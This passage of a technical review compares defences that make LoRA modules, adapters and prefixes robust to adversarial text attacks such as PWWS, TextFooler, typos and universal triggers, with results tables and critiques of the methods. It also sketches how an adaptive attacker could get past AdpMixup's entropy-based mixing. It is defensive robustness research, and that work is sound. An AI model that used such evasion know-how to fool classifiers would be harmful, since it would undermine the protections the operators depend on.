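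### SDBN and its three kinds of perturbation

Cohen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about modules. They applied their method, SDBN (*Small Data, Big Noise*, from the paper's title), to adapters, BitFit, LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed base model). Training starts with ordinary passes, usually three, and then switches to perturbed inputs. SDBN's three variants differ in the set of changes they cover.

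Plain SDBN uses the five-part step described above, which moves every number in the embeddings by 0.0001. SDBN-h adds real typos. For each text x, it picks one of seven types of edit at random, such as deleting a character, swapping two neighbours or substituting a Cyrillic lookalike, and tries it at every possible position. It then keeps the variant z with the largest value of ⟨g, E(z) − E(x)⟩, where E gives a text's embeddings and g is the gradient from the clean pass. This product estimates how much each typo would raise the error without running the model on every variant. Part of each batch gets the chosen typos and the rest gets the plain perturbation. SDBN-p is meant for tasks in which the model writes an answer. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, writes several variants of each training text that preserve its meaning. The program then runs the defended model on all of them and trains on the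 one with the largest error.

Typos need separate treatment because they can change how the tokeniser splits a word. "Card" is one token, while "crd" becomes two, "c" and "rd", which puts the edited sentence far outside any small region around the original. Results on BLESS, the word-relation task, show the consequence for DeBERTa-v3 trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples.

| Training | Clean (%) | Character deleted | Characters swapped | Character doubled |
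|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| NEFTune | 89.08 | 61.19 | 57.22 | 69.42 |
| SDBN | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| SDBN-h | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

Plain SDBN had no measurable effect against typos. SDBN-h added 4 to 6 points, but all three test edits are among the seven types it trains on, so the table doesn't show whether it helps against other kinds of typo. Its selection rule is also questionable, because the gradient predicts the error reliably only close to the original embeddings. Cohen and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the gradient to choose among GPT-5.2's variants, yet they introduced SDBN-h because typos produce embeddings far from the originals. The rule may be choosing typos little better than at random, and training on typos alone may account for most of the gain.

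Cohen and colleagues tested SDBN-p on answering questions about passages (SQuAD) and tweets (TweetQA). They trained each module on only 200 examples. The SQuAD scores below are exact matches, and the TweetQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. The noise differs from row to row.

| Task and model | Training | Clean | First noise | Second noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B (words swapped; homophones) | Ordinary LoRA | 58.92 | 32.44 | 47.28 |
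| | SMART | 52.64 | 28.44 | 40.52 |
| | FreeLB | 57.00 | 31.64 | 44.04 |
| | SDBN-p | 59.84 | 35.08 | 52.20 |
| SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B (keyboard typos; doubled characters) | Ordinary LoRA | 58.00 | 47.44 | 48.28 |
| | FreeLB | 53.92 | 49.32 | 49.68 |
| | SDBN-p | 72.84 | 69.04 | 69.52 |
| TweetQA, Llama-2-7B (character deleted; word deleted) | Ordinary LoRA | 68.09 | 51.56 | 56.06 |
| | SMART | 66.71 | 49.54 | 51.13 |
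| | FreeLB | 76.57 | 60.59 | 60.79 |
| | SDBN-p | 80.81 | 65.55 | 64.15 |

With Qwen, SDBN-p gained 15 points on clean questions and 21 or more on noisy ones, so it did more than improve the model's general performance on the task. But it had a large advantage over the other methods, because GPT-5.2 wrote five or ten new versions of every training example only for SDBN-p. None of the compared methods trained on a randomly chosen GPT-5.2 version, so the results don't show whether choosing the worst one matters.

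The same results suggest that older methods may not work as well on modules. With LoRA, FreeLB helped considerably on TweetQA and was slightly harmful on SQuAD with the smaller model. SMART did worse than ordinary training in both experiments shown here. Its consistency term is similar to the KL term that ruined Yang and Liu's prefixes, and it may have failed for a similar reason.

### Why LoRA gained so much on Banking77

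The headline result for SDBN comes from DeBERTa-v3 on a small subset of Banking77. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Cohen and colleagues added SDBN to each training method.

| Method | Average | Clean | Words replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +19.6 | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +12.8 | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
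| Adapter | +9.7 | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +0.9 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of parameters focuses the adversarial signal, whereas a full model overfits to the perturbed examples. A simpler explanation that fits the table at least as well is that SDBN made up for the modules' poor ordinary training. Every module gained more accuracy on clean questions than on noisy ones, so the gap between the two grew. Cohen and colleagues report neither the size of the subset nor the accuracies before SDBN, so the full model may just have had less room to improve.

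Their other results show the same pattern. For BERT-base with LoRA, SDBN raised clean accuracy on Banking77 from 36.29% to 43.30% with 5% of the training data, from 66.42% to 72.86% with 10%, and from 91.56% to 91.77% with all of it. The last difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so an operator with plenty of labelled data can expect little improvement on clean text from plain SDBN.

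The radius of 0.0001 also makes it doubtful that plain SDBN works by covering real edits. In Yang and Liu's word-level version, a perturbation spread evenly over a 1,024-number vector could move each number by 5/32, or about 0.16, more than 1,500 times that radius. This comparison is rough because the base models scale their embeddings differently. But when Cohen and colleagues raised their radius to 0.01, accuracy fell to 4.41%, which suggests that a movement of that size already makes words hard to tell apart. A movement a hundred times smaller is unlikely to reach from any word to its synonym. It may still smooth the classifier's responses, which could help a module with few training examples.

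Accuracy is also sensitive to the radius of the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues chose 0.0001 because it gave the best accuracy, 72.86%. At ten times that radius, accuracy was 63.03%, worse than with ordinary training. The 72.86% figure also appears in their main results, so they seem to have tuned the radius on scores they then reported. Where they applied the perturbation mattered even more. In a separate test, accuracy was 57.64% when they perturbed the embeddings and between 6% and 7% when they perturbed an inner layer. This doesn't rule out perturbing inner layers in general. Latent adversarial training does so, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies it in classifiers built on large language models.

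SDBN needs much less computation than adversarial prefix-tuning because it takes one search step, while Yang and Liu took ten. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, with batches of 32 Banking77 sentences and LoRA, an ordinary training step took 116 milliseconds, SDBN 163, SDBN-h 171 and SDBN-p 212. Plain SDBN increased step time by 27% to 40% across the four kinds of module. Peak memory rose from 68.6 to at most 68.7 GiB. These figures exclude generating the variants with GPT-5.2. For TweetQA, Cohen and colleagues asked for ten new variants of each of 200 examples in each of 16 passes, or 32,000 in all. A task with SST-2's 6,920 examples would need over a million on the same schedule.

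None of this evidence involves an attacker. Cohen and colleagues made between one and five edits of a given type to each Banking77 test sentence, regardless of their effect on the classifier. A classifier can handle most random edits even if nearly every sentence has one edit that would cause an error, which a searching attack such as PWWS would look for. Testing plain SDBN against such an attack is particularly worthwhile because it uses a single gradient step. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that single-step adversarial training is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model learns to resist one-step perturbations but remains vulnerable to those found by a longer search.

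### LoRA modules under a searching attack

Abouzaid and colleagues ran search-based attacks on LoRA modules trained with FreeLB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and character edits. FreeLB was only a baseline for their own defence, which combines several models and can refuse to answer.

| Task | Clean, undefended (%) | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, FreeLB |
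|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 51.76 | 76.33 | 24.46 | 67.29 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.60 | 82.14 | 40.60 | 65.03 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.00 | 46.77 | 50.99 | 43.76 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.14 | 74.11 | 48.03 | 22.11 |

On FEVER and SIQA, FreeLB made the module both more accurate and far more robust. On CSQA, it raised clean accuracy by 6 points but cut accuracy under attack by more than half. An operator who looked only at clean test scores would have judged FreeLB a success on all four tasks.

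These numbers should be treated with caution. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than on clean questions, which should not happen when an attack keeps only edits that make the model do worse. For FreeLB on FEVER, accuracy under attack and the attack's reported success rate add up to 110%, when they should add up to 100% because the model answers every question. Some cells in the preprint's tables still contain "TBC". The results are a reason to test each task separately, but the exact figures may well change.

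"Adversarial" in the name of a module method can refer to changes in the module's weights rather than in the text. *Improving Text Processing via Adversarial Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADV-LoRA, which perturbs the module's parameters during training, but not the input, to make fine-tuning more stable. A module that tolerates small changes to its weights may not tolerate a changed word, so an operator would have to test that separately.

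Abouzaid and colleagues attribute FreeLB's uneven results to the mismatch between smooth perturbations in training and whole-word changes in the attack. Yang and Liu's failure with universal triggers and plain SDBN's failure with typos are consistent with this explanation. The mismatch is also the main argument for training on texts that a real attack produces, even though finding them takes a slow search for every training example.

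## Adding attacked text to the training data, and mixing one adapter per attack

Adversarial data augmentation avoids the mismatch by training the module on real edits, such as typos and synonyms. The operator runs an attack on the training texts, gives each altered text the label of its original, and trains on both versions.

The search for these edits makes augmentation slow. For a sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each, trying each replacement on its own takes 50 runs of the model. Ordinary training on the same sentence takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

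### Prefixes trained on attacked reviews

Yang and Liu trained prefixes for GPT-2 medium on SST-2 with texts from PWWS, VIPER or SCPN, using one attack per prefix. With PWWS texts, accuracy under PWWS was 48.11% after 20 passes and 56.62% after 100. Adversarial training on vectors had reached only about 31%. But over the same 80 passes, accuracy under VIPER fell from 42.12% to 23.01%. The other two attacks gave these results:

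| Texts added | Passes | Clean (%) | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| VIPER | 20 | 82.59 | 38.93 | 53.32 | 50.85 | 37.51 | 10.49 |
| VIPER | 50 | 90.06 | 36.02 | 63.64 | 45.47 | 30.97 | 21.03 |
| VIPER | 100 | 93.63 | 25.54 | 52.22 | 36.19 | 21.75 | 5.22 |
| SCPN | 20 | 72.27 | 41.35 | 40.14 | 54.64 | 42.17 | 16.20 |
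| SCPN | 50 | 87.64 | 34.32 | 43.33 | 62.93 | 35.04 | 10.38 |
| SCPN | 100 | 89.13 | 28.45 | 39.32 | 59.91 | 23.39 | 2.69 |

Each prefix ended up best against the attack it was trained on. Resistance to the other attacks mostly faded as training went on, which Yang and Liu attribute, in the case of PWWS augmentation, to overfitting to one attack.

Overfitting to a particular attack probably explains only some of the lost robustness, because prefixes trained on perturbed vectors had no such attack to overfit to and also became less robust between 20 and 100 passes. The early scores also overstate robustness. After 20 passes, the prefix trained on SCPN texts labelled only 72% of clean reviews correctly, so its answers may have depended too little on the text for an attack to change many of them.

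The benefit also carried over to some other attacks. After 100 passes, the prefix trained on SCPN's paraphrases still scored 39.32% under VIPER's character swaps, compared with 1.92% for the ordinary prefix. The gains under PWWS and TextBugger were smaller, at 9 to 15 points. By the end of training, there was no benefit against universal triggers.

### The price of a new attack

Yang and Liu also timed augmentation on SST-2.

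| Training | GPU minutes per pass | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefix | 3.7 | 6 hours |
| Perturbed vectors | 17.7 | 30 hours |
| VIPER texts | 47.3 | 79 hours |
| PWWS texts | 82.5 | 138 hours |
| SCPN texts | 285.3 | 476 hours |

They did not run augmentation on the two larger data sets. Training for 25 passes over SNLI would take about three weeks on one GPU if PWWS slowed it by the same factor of 22.

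The times are per pass, so Yang and Liu seem to have generated new altered texts on every pass. For the two blind attacks, VIPER and SCPN, an operator could instead alter the training set once and reuse the result. This would cut SCPN's 20 days to about 17 hours, most of it ordinary training on twice as many sentences. PWWS texts, however, go out of date, because those that fool the prefix early in training may not fool it later.

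Like training on perturbed vectors, adding attacked text to the training data doesn't increase storage or serving requirements, but keeping the defense up to date takes more computation. Suppose an operator has a hundred tasks the size of SST-2 and a new attack as slow as PWWS appears. Retraining every prefix against it at Yang and Liu's speed would take 13,750 GPU hours, or about 570 days on one GPU. The operator would have to repeat this for the next attack, and keep the older attacks' texts in the training set to avoid becoming more vulnerable to them again.

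### Mixup and AMDA

Si, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) that augmentation covers too little of what an attacker could try. Each word in the ten-word sentence above can stay as it is or become one of five synonyms, which gives 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible versions, and augmentation adds one of them. Augmentation can also lower clean accuracy, because attacked texts differ from ordinary ones.

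Their remedy uses mixup, a technique that had worked well on images. Mixup invents training examples by blending two existing ones, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ):

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The program draws λ, the first text's share of the blend, at random between 0 and 1. If the first text is positive, the second is negative and λ is 0.7, the target output for the blend is 70% positive and 30% negative. Words can't be averaged, so Si and colleagues blend the vectors inside the model at layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random. The TMix variant blends the vectors of all the tokens, while SMix blends only the first token's vector, which BERT uses for classification.

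Adversarial and Mixup Data Augmentation (AMDA) applies mixup to a training set that already contains attacked texts. The two texts in each blend can be both original, both attacked, or one of each. The model trains on the unblended texts as usual and on the blends with a KL term that pulls its output towards the blended label. This term has a fixed target, unlike the one that ruined Yang and Liu's prefixes, which compared two outputs of a model still in training.

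Si and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar but more thoroughly pretrained model. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. IMDB is a collection of long film reviews.

| Model, data and attack | Ordinary | Augmentation | AMDA (TMix) | AMDA (SMix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.83 | 27.18 | 38.82 | 31.52 |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 2.97 | 9.01 | 13.23 | 17.35 |
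| RoBERTa, SST-2, PWWS | 28.39 | 25.26 | 36.74 | 41.85 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 6.35 | 12.50 | 51.84 | 49.18 |
| RoBERTa, AG's News, PWWS | 47.50 | 66.97 | 69.74 | 70.00 |
| RoBERTa, AG's News, TextFooler | 25.53 | 44.61 | 56.32 | 51.32 |

AMDA beat plain augmentation in every row, and its clean accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of ordinary training. The gain on IMDB is large, but it was measured on only 488 test reviews. The best result on SST-2 is still below chance.

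Each model was trained on texts from the same attack used to test it, so the table shows better coverage of one attack's search space but not whether AMDA helps against a different attack. The table also has no direct results for small modules. The blending happens in the activations, which a frozen base model also has, so nothing obvious prevents an operator from training a module this way. A new attack would still require a new search and retraining.

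The same paper shows that testing a defence on saved attack texts can overstate its robustness. Si and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with PWWS on SST-2, which cut its accuracy to 19.17%, and saved the altered texts. They then retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The new model's accuracy was 44.98% on the saved texts but 18.73% when PWWS attacked it afresh. With TextFooler on IMDB, the retrained model scored 76.64% on saved texts and 1.64% under a fresh attack. Si and colleagues therefore generated new attacks for every model in the table above.

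### How AdpMixup mixes adapters

AdpMixup, Nguyen and Le's method, mixes weights instead of training examples, so a new attack requires one new adapter and no changes to the existing ones. It builds on model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, and AdapterSoup, which Chronopoulou and colleagues proposed in 2023. A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models to gain robustness without running them all, but it works badly when those weights differ too much. AdapterSoup averages adapters instead. Nguyen and Le expect adapters to average better than whole models because the adapted models share all but a small set of weights.

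AdpMixup trains one adapter on clean texts and one on the texts from each known attack. It then builds a separate mixture for every input. With one known attack, the module for input x is

Φ(x) = β(x)·Φ_clean + (1 − β(x))·Φ_adv

so β = 1 gives the clean adapter and β = 0 the adversarial one. AdpMixup sets β by entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability p over the possible labels:

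H(p) = −Σ p·log p

Entropy is near zero for a confident prediction and highest when all labels are equally likely. Nguyen and Le assume that the clean adapter is confident on clean texts and unsure on attacked ones, an assumption that some detectors share. To set the scale, they run the clean adapter on 100 clean training texts and record the lowest and highest entropy, and do the same for the adversarial adapter on 100 attacked texts. Two scores follow:

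a_clean = (max_clean − H_clean(x)) / (max_clean − min_clean)
a_adv = (H_adv(x) − min_adv) / (max_adv − min_adv)
β(x) = (a_clean + a_adv) / 2

Nguyen and Le write out the first formula but describe the second only as a "minimum normalization". The version of the second formula given here fits how they use the score. The clean adapter's share goes up when it is confident or when the adversarial adapter is unsure.

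Suppose that both adapters' recorded entropies run from 0.05 to 0.65, and that someone submits a positive review with a damaging typo. The clean adapter gives it a 75% chance of being negative, which has an entropy of 0.56 with natural logarithms. The adversarial adapter gives a 95% chance of positive, with an entropy of 0.20. Then

a_clean = (0.65 − 0.56) / 0.60 = 0.15
a_adv = (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.25
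β = (0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.20

The mixture is 20% clean adapter and 80% adversarial adapter, and the model runs once more with this mixture to produce the final label.

With m known attacks, each adversarial adapter gets its own coefficient βⱼ, and AdpMixup averages the m mixtures:

Φ(x) = (1/m)·Σⱼ [ βⱼ·Φ_clean + (1 − βⱼ)·Φ_adv,j ]

For three attacks with coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the clean adapter gets half the weight, and the adversarial adapters get about 27%, 17% and 7%.

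Averaging adapter weights is not the same as averaging what the adapters do. Leaving out the nonlinear function between an adapter's squeezing matrix D and its expanding matrix U, the mixture of two adapters computes

β²·U₁D₁ + β(1 − β)·(U₁D₂ + U₂D₁) + (1 − β)²·U₂D₂

The middle terms join half of one adapter to half of the other, and those halves never trained together. At β = 0.5, these terms make up half of the total weight. The result is sensible only if the inner numbers serve similar purposes in both adapters, which is more likely if the adapters started training from the same point.

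### Results on known and unknown attacks

Nguyen and Le tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on five binary classification tasks: SST-2, IMDB, RTE, MRPC (paraphrase detection) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They used four word-level attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PS) and two they classed as character-level (DeepWordBug and TextBugger). The table shows average accuracy on clean texts, then on attacked texts, when training and testing use the same attack. AdvTrain is ordinary augmentation, which trains a single model on clean and attacked texts together.

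| Method | RoBERTa, word attacks (%) | RoBERTa, character attacks | BERT, word attacks | BERT, character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 91.7 / 49.7 | 91.7 / 59.3 | 84.0 / 50.0 | 84.0 / 50.6 |
| Attacked texts only | 55.7 / 69.8 | 53.1 / 78.7 | 61.3 / 69.2 | 50.0 / 73.2 |
| AdvTrain | 89.8 / 65.6 | 89.2 / 71.6 | 81.8 / 61.1 | 82.3 / 66.9 |
| ModelSoup | 77.1 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 64.8 | 70.0 / 54.4 | 67.4 / 57.4 |
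| AdapterSoup | 90.6 / 66.7 | 90.4 / 72.9 | 82.4 / 64.6 | 82.3 / 70.2 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 / 71.4 | 91.8 / 76.6 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.1 / 71.0 |

(One figure looks like an error. The detailed results for RoBERTa trained only on word-attacked texts average 72.8% on attacked texts, not 69.8%.)

AdpMixup kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and beat AdvTrain on attacked texts in all four settings. With RoBERTa and word attacks, it led by an average of 10.5 points on IMDB but only about 3 on QNLI and MRPC. Nguyen and Le's efficiency comparison lists AdvTrain as a whole model, so the table apparently omits the simplest alternative for a modular deployment, a single adapter trained on both clean and attacked texts.

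Most of the gain came from simple averaging. AdapterSoup, which weights both adapters equally, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on word-attacked texts from 49.7% to 66.7%. AdpMixup, which chooses the mixture for each input, added another 4.7 points and raised accuracy on clean texts by one point. For BERT under character attacks, it added 0.8 points to both attacked and clean accuracy. An operator can average two adapters once, store the result as a single module and run it once per text, so AdpMixup's extra work is needed only for the gains beyond averaging.

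Fixed averaging did much worse with more attacks. In tests on word-level attacks left out of training, the results for RoBERTa were as follows.

| Known attacks | AdapterSoup, clean / attacked (%) | AdpMixup, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6 / 64.7 | 91.6 / 65.7 |
| 2 | 87.3 / 62.1 | 89.6 / 68.0 |
| 3 | 76.4 / 59.8 | 91.6 / 69.1 |

If AdapterSoup weights all its adapters equally, the clean adapter's share falls from a half to a quarter as the number of known attacks rises from one to three, which could explain much of the lost clean accuracy. AdpMixup can keep most of the weight on the clean adapter when an input looks clean. An average that always gave the clean adapter half the weight would be a fairer baseline, and would still need only one stored module.

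Protection also carried over between kinds of attack. RoBERTa adapters trained on character attacks raised average accuracy on word-attacked texts from 49.7% to about 62%, and adapters trained on word attacks raised accuracy on character-attacked texts from about 59% to 65%. It is surprising that training on typos helped so much against synonyms. Both kinds of attack chose texts for their ability to mislead a classifier, and the adapters may have learned from that shared property.

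### Texts saved from an earlier attack

Nguyen and Le describe training and testing on data sets of attacked texts, and their results show that they did not attack each classifier separately. The RoBERTa model trained only on word-attacked texts labelled 55.7% of clean texts correctly and about 70% of attacked ones. An attack aimed at that model could not have raised its accuracy, so the attacked texts must have been made by attacking another model.

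In Si and colleagues' experiment, BERT with a new random seed and no defence scored about 45% on saved SST-2 texts from PWWS and TextFooler. Nguyen and Le's undefended BERT scored 40.2% and 52.5% on theirs. The teams used different attack settings, but their similar scores suggest that all the attacked scores in the AdpMixup table, including the undefended ones, may be far higher than they would be under a fresh attack.

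Some of the adversarial adapters may also have learned a shortcut. BERT trained only on PWWS texts from SST-2 labelled 82.6% of attacked reviews correctly but only 19.3% of clean ones. That is far below chance, so this classifier had learned to reverse the labels of clean reviews. An attack succeeds when a normally trained model mislabels the text, and with two classes, the correct label is then the opposite of that model's answer. Training only on such texts rewards an adapter for reversing the normal answer. Clean accuracy was similarly low after training on TextFooler (23.6%) and TextBugger (23.2%). For RoBERTa on SST-2, it was mostly near 50%, so reversal can't fully explain the poor results on clean reviews.

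AdpMixup may work partly by following the clean adapter's answer when that adapter is confident and leaning towards the opposite answer when it isn't. This succeeds on saved texts because most of them lie close to the decision boundary, where the clean adapter has low confidence.

Suppose an attacker keeps editing the review in the earlier example until the clean adapter gives a 99% chance of negative, while the adversarial adapter still gives a 95% chance of positive. The clean adapter's entropy drops to 0.06, a_clean rises to 0.99, and β becomes (0.99 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.62. The mixture now gives most of its weight to the clean adapter, which is wrong, because its entropy is low. The entropy rule therefore fails on the inputs where the clean adapter most needs correcting.

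Nguyen and Le report no adaptive attack. Running one would be easy, because PWWS and TextFooler could query the finished system and keep whatever edits got past both the entropy calculation and the mixing. The existing results support the claim that AdpMixup handles texts aimed at another classifier, which is a realistic threat when an attacker can't query the service, but they don't show how it would fare against an attacker who can.

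### Adapters stored and passes run

With m known attacks, AdpMixup stores m + 1 adapters for each task. Nguyen and Le treat this storage as roughly constant because adapters are small beside the base model, but the number matters in a modular deployment, where the adapter is the main thing stored for each new task. Their RoBERTa-large adapters reduce each vector from 1,024 numbers to 64. With two adapters in each of 24 layers, this comes to about 6.3 million parameters, or 24 MB at 4 bytes each. Protecting against three attacks would raise storage from 24 MB to 97 MB per task, and from 2.4 GB to 9.7 GB for a hundred tasks. A hundred full copies of the same model would still take well over ten times as much.

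The computation per input is a bigger drawback. AdpMixup runs the model once with the clean adapter and once with each of the m adversarial adapters to get the entropies, then once more with the mixture. That makes m + 2 passes, or five for three attacks. The last pass is also awkward to batch. In an ordinary modular deployment, many inputs can share a stored module, but AdpMixup creates a new set of weights for each input. A batch of 32 texts would therefore need 32 different mixtures in memory, or about 770 MB of adapters.

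Nguyen and Le propose a shortcut for deployments where attacks are rare. The system runs the clean adapter first and runs the others only if the clean adapter's coefficient falls below a threshold. They test this on 1,000 inputs, 15% of them attacked. With a threshold of 0.4, the system misses a quarter of the attacked texts and needs the other adapters for at most about 30% of inputs. Accuracy falls from 88.3% to 85.6%. They estimate that m known attacks require about 0.3m passes per input, but this omits the clean pass that every input needs and the final pass with the mixture. With both included, three known attacks require an average of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 passes per input.

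That saving may cancel the whole benefit of AdpMixup. On average, the RoBERTa classifier trained only on clean texts correctly labels 91.7% of clean texts and about 53% of attacked texts across all six attacks. On a stream with 15% attacked texts, it would be right 0.85 × 91.7 + 0.15 × 53 ≈ 85.9% of the time. This is slightly better than the shortcut, and the classifier needs only one adapter and one pass. The calculation uses averages over all tasks and attacks, and the 1,000 test inputs may have been harder than average, but even without the shortcut, AdpMixup was only two or three points better than no defence on such a stream.

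AdpMixup is clearly easier to maintain than augmentation. A new attack requires one more adapter per task, and the operator never has to retrain the clean adapter or the ones for older attacks. The operator still has to search for attacked texts. At Yang and Liu's speed, attacking SST-2's training sentences once with PWWS takes about 75 GPU minutes on top of the training time, so a hundred tasks of that size would need about 125 GPU hours of searching. That is under 1% of the time it would take to retrain all hundred prefixes with a new search on every pass. Much of the saving comes from searching only once, which an operator could also do with plain augmentation.

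In Nguyen and Le's tests, the mixing coefficients gave more weight to adapters trained on word attacks when the input came from a word attack, and likewise for character attacks. An operator could therefore also log the coefficients to learn what kind of attack is under way, although a clever attacker could distort that record too.

### Later work on merging modules

Later researchers have mostly chosen one mixture in advance instead of a new one for each input. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) tries random mixing ratios when merging whole 13-billion-parameter language models specialised in following instructions, mathematics or programming. Under StressTest, one of the three prompt attacks tested, the resulting models were in most cases more robust than those merged in the ordinary way. Merging whole models gives up the shared base, so this is of limited use to an operator with many small modules.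 *Locket* (2025), which is closer to AdpMixup, trains LoRA modules against perturbations of the embeddings and inner layers, then merges them with fixed scaling factors. It aims to lock certain features of a language model so that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, can't unlock them. Like AdapterSoup, a fixed merge needs only one pass per input.

Evidence from outside security suggests that mixing modules may lower quality. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) studies models that describe human movements in words, with a LoRA module for each of five successive tasks. It compares picking the most suitable module for each input with merging the best two. With no attacker involved, picking one gave better descriptions on all five measures. Merging may do less harm in AdpMixup, because clean and adversarial adapters for the same task are presumably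 more alike than modules for different tasks.

AdpMixup runs every adapter separately before computing its mixture, so it already has every adapter's prediction. It could use the most confident prediction, or average the predictions with the same coefficients, and skip the final pass. For three known attacks, this would take four passes instead of five and would avoid pairing halves of different adapters, which never trained together. Nguyen and Le don't compare AdpMixup with either alternative, so it isn't clear that merging the weights improves on them.

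## Robust prefix-tuning: adjusting the prefix at test time

Unlike augmentation and AdpMixup, Yang and Liu's own defence, robust prefix-tuning, doesn't need examples of an attack to defend against it. It leaves the base model and the stored prefix unchanged, and tunes a second, temporary prefix for each incoming batch of texts. These texts have no labels, so the system can't tune the prefix to reduce classification errors. Yang and Liu instead look in the activations for signs that a text has misled the model.

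### Tuning an extra prefix for each batch

THUMT Blog's *robust prefix tuning* (2022), the researchers' own account of the method, explains that the GPT-2 classifier gives its answer at the marker's position and that the marker is the same for every input. The answer can therefore change only if the activations at that position change, so an attack that flips the label must have disturbed them. Yang and Liu assume that correctly classified texts produce activations within a limited region, and that moving a disturbed activation back towards that region tends to restore the right answer.

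The operator prepares each task once, in three steps:

1. The model processes the training texts with the ordinary prefix attached, and the program keeps the texts that the model labels correctly.
2. For each of these texts, the program records the activation at the answer position in the bottom three layers, which are the ones nearest the input. Each activation is a row of 1,024 numbers.
3. In each of the three layers, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the recorded activations vary most. The leading directions span a flat region called a subspace. The program builds a matrix Q that projects any activation onto the nearest point of that subspace.

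Four more steps follow for every batch that the classifier receives:

1. The program adds an extra prefix P′ to the stored prefix P. P′ starts at zero, so at first it has no effect.
2. The model processes the batch, and the program measures how far the activations at the answer position lie from the subspace.
3. The program works backwards to find how P′ affects this distance, and adjusts P′ to reduce it. It repeats the second and third steps 5 or 10 times.
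4. The model classifies the batch with P + P′, and the program discards P′.

For one text and one layer j, the loss is the distance

‖h⁽ʲ⁾ − h⁽ʲ⁾Q⁽ʲ⁾‖₂,

where h⁽ʲ⁾ is the activation at the answer position. The formula contains no label and no information about any attack.

Using only the bottom three layers saves storage, since matrices for all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium would take 96 MB per task. It also allows disturbances to be corrected before the other 21 layers process them. Because the loss doesn't depend on those later layers, an efficient program could run only the bottom three during tuning. In these three layers, a 10-position prefix has 3 × 2 × 10 × 1,024 = 61,440 numbers, which are the only ones tuning can change.

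### Projection and distance in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of 1,024, and that the correctly classified training texts gave (4, 2), (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (−4, −2). All four points lie on a line through the origin with direction v = (2, 1)/√5. PCA would keep this one direction, and the projection matrix would be

Q = vᵀv = [0.8 0.4; 0.4 0.2],

with the semicolon separating the two rows.

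An attack then moves a review's activation from (4, 2) to (3, 4). Its projection is

(3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4, 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2) = (4, 2).

The difference between the activation and its projection is (−1, 2), which has length √5, or about 2.24. If tuning P′ moves the activation to (3.8, 2.4), the projection is still (4, 2), but the distance drops to √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. The next layer then receives an activation close to the one the unaltered review would have produced.

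The correction works here because the attack pushed the activation at right angles to the line. It would fail if positive reviews clustered around (4, 2) and negative ones around (−4, −2), and an attack moved a positive review's activation along the line to (−4, −2). The label would flip, but the activation's distance from the line would be zero, so P′ would stay at zero. The loss measures only how much an activation differs from those of correctly classified texts in general, so it can't detect that the activation resembles those of the wrong class.

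### Results on three data sets

On SST-2, robust prefix-tuning raised accuracy from 16.64% to 50.36% under PWWS and from 5.05% to 85.72% under universal triggers. Clean accuracy was essentially unchanged. Adversarial training of the prefix reached only about 31% under PWWS and at most 9% under the triggers. Yang and Liu also report gains under the other three attacks, and according to the THUMT Blog, the extra prefix improved adversarially trained prefixes as well as ordinary ones.

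Even so, 50% on a task with two labels is no better than chance. The result for triggers is much more impressive, because neither adversarial training nor augmentation had given the prefix any lasting protection against them. This defence may work unusually well against triggers. A trigger puts the same three tokens before every text of a class, so it probably disturbs the activations of all the texts in a batch in a similar way, and a single extra prefix can undo a disturbance they share.

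The method also helped on AG's News and SNLI, but the gain on AG's News under VIPER was small. VIPER's lookalike characters can turn a common word into a series of tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. If the model can no longer recognise the words that identify a news story's topic, moving the activation towards the subspace can't recover them.

### Effects of sharing a batch

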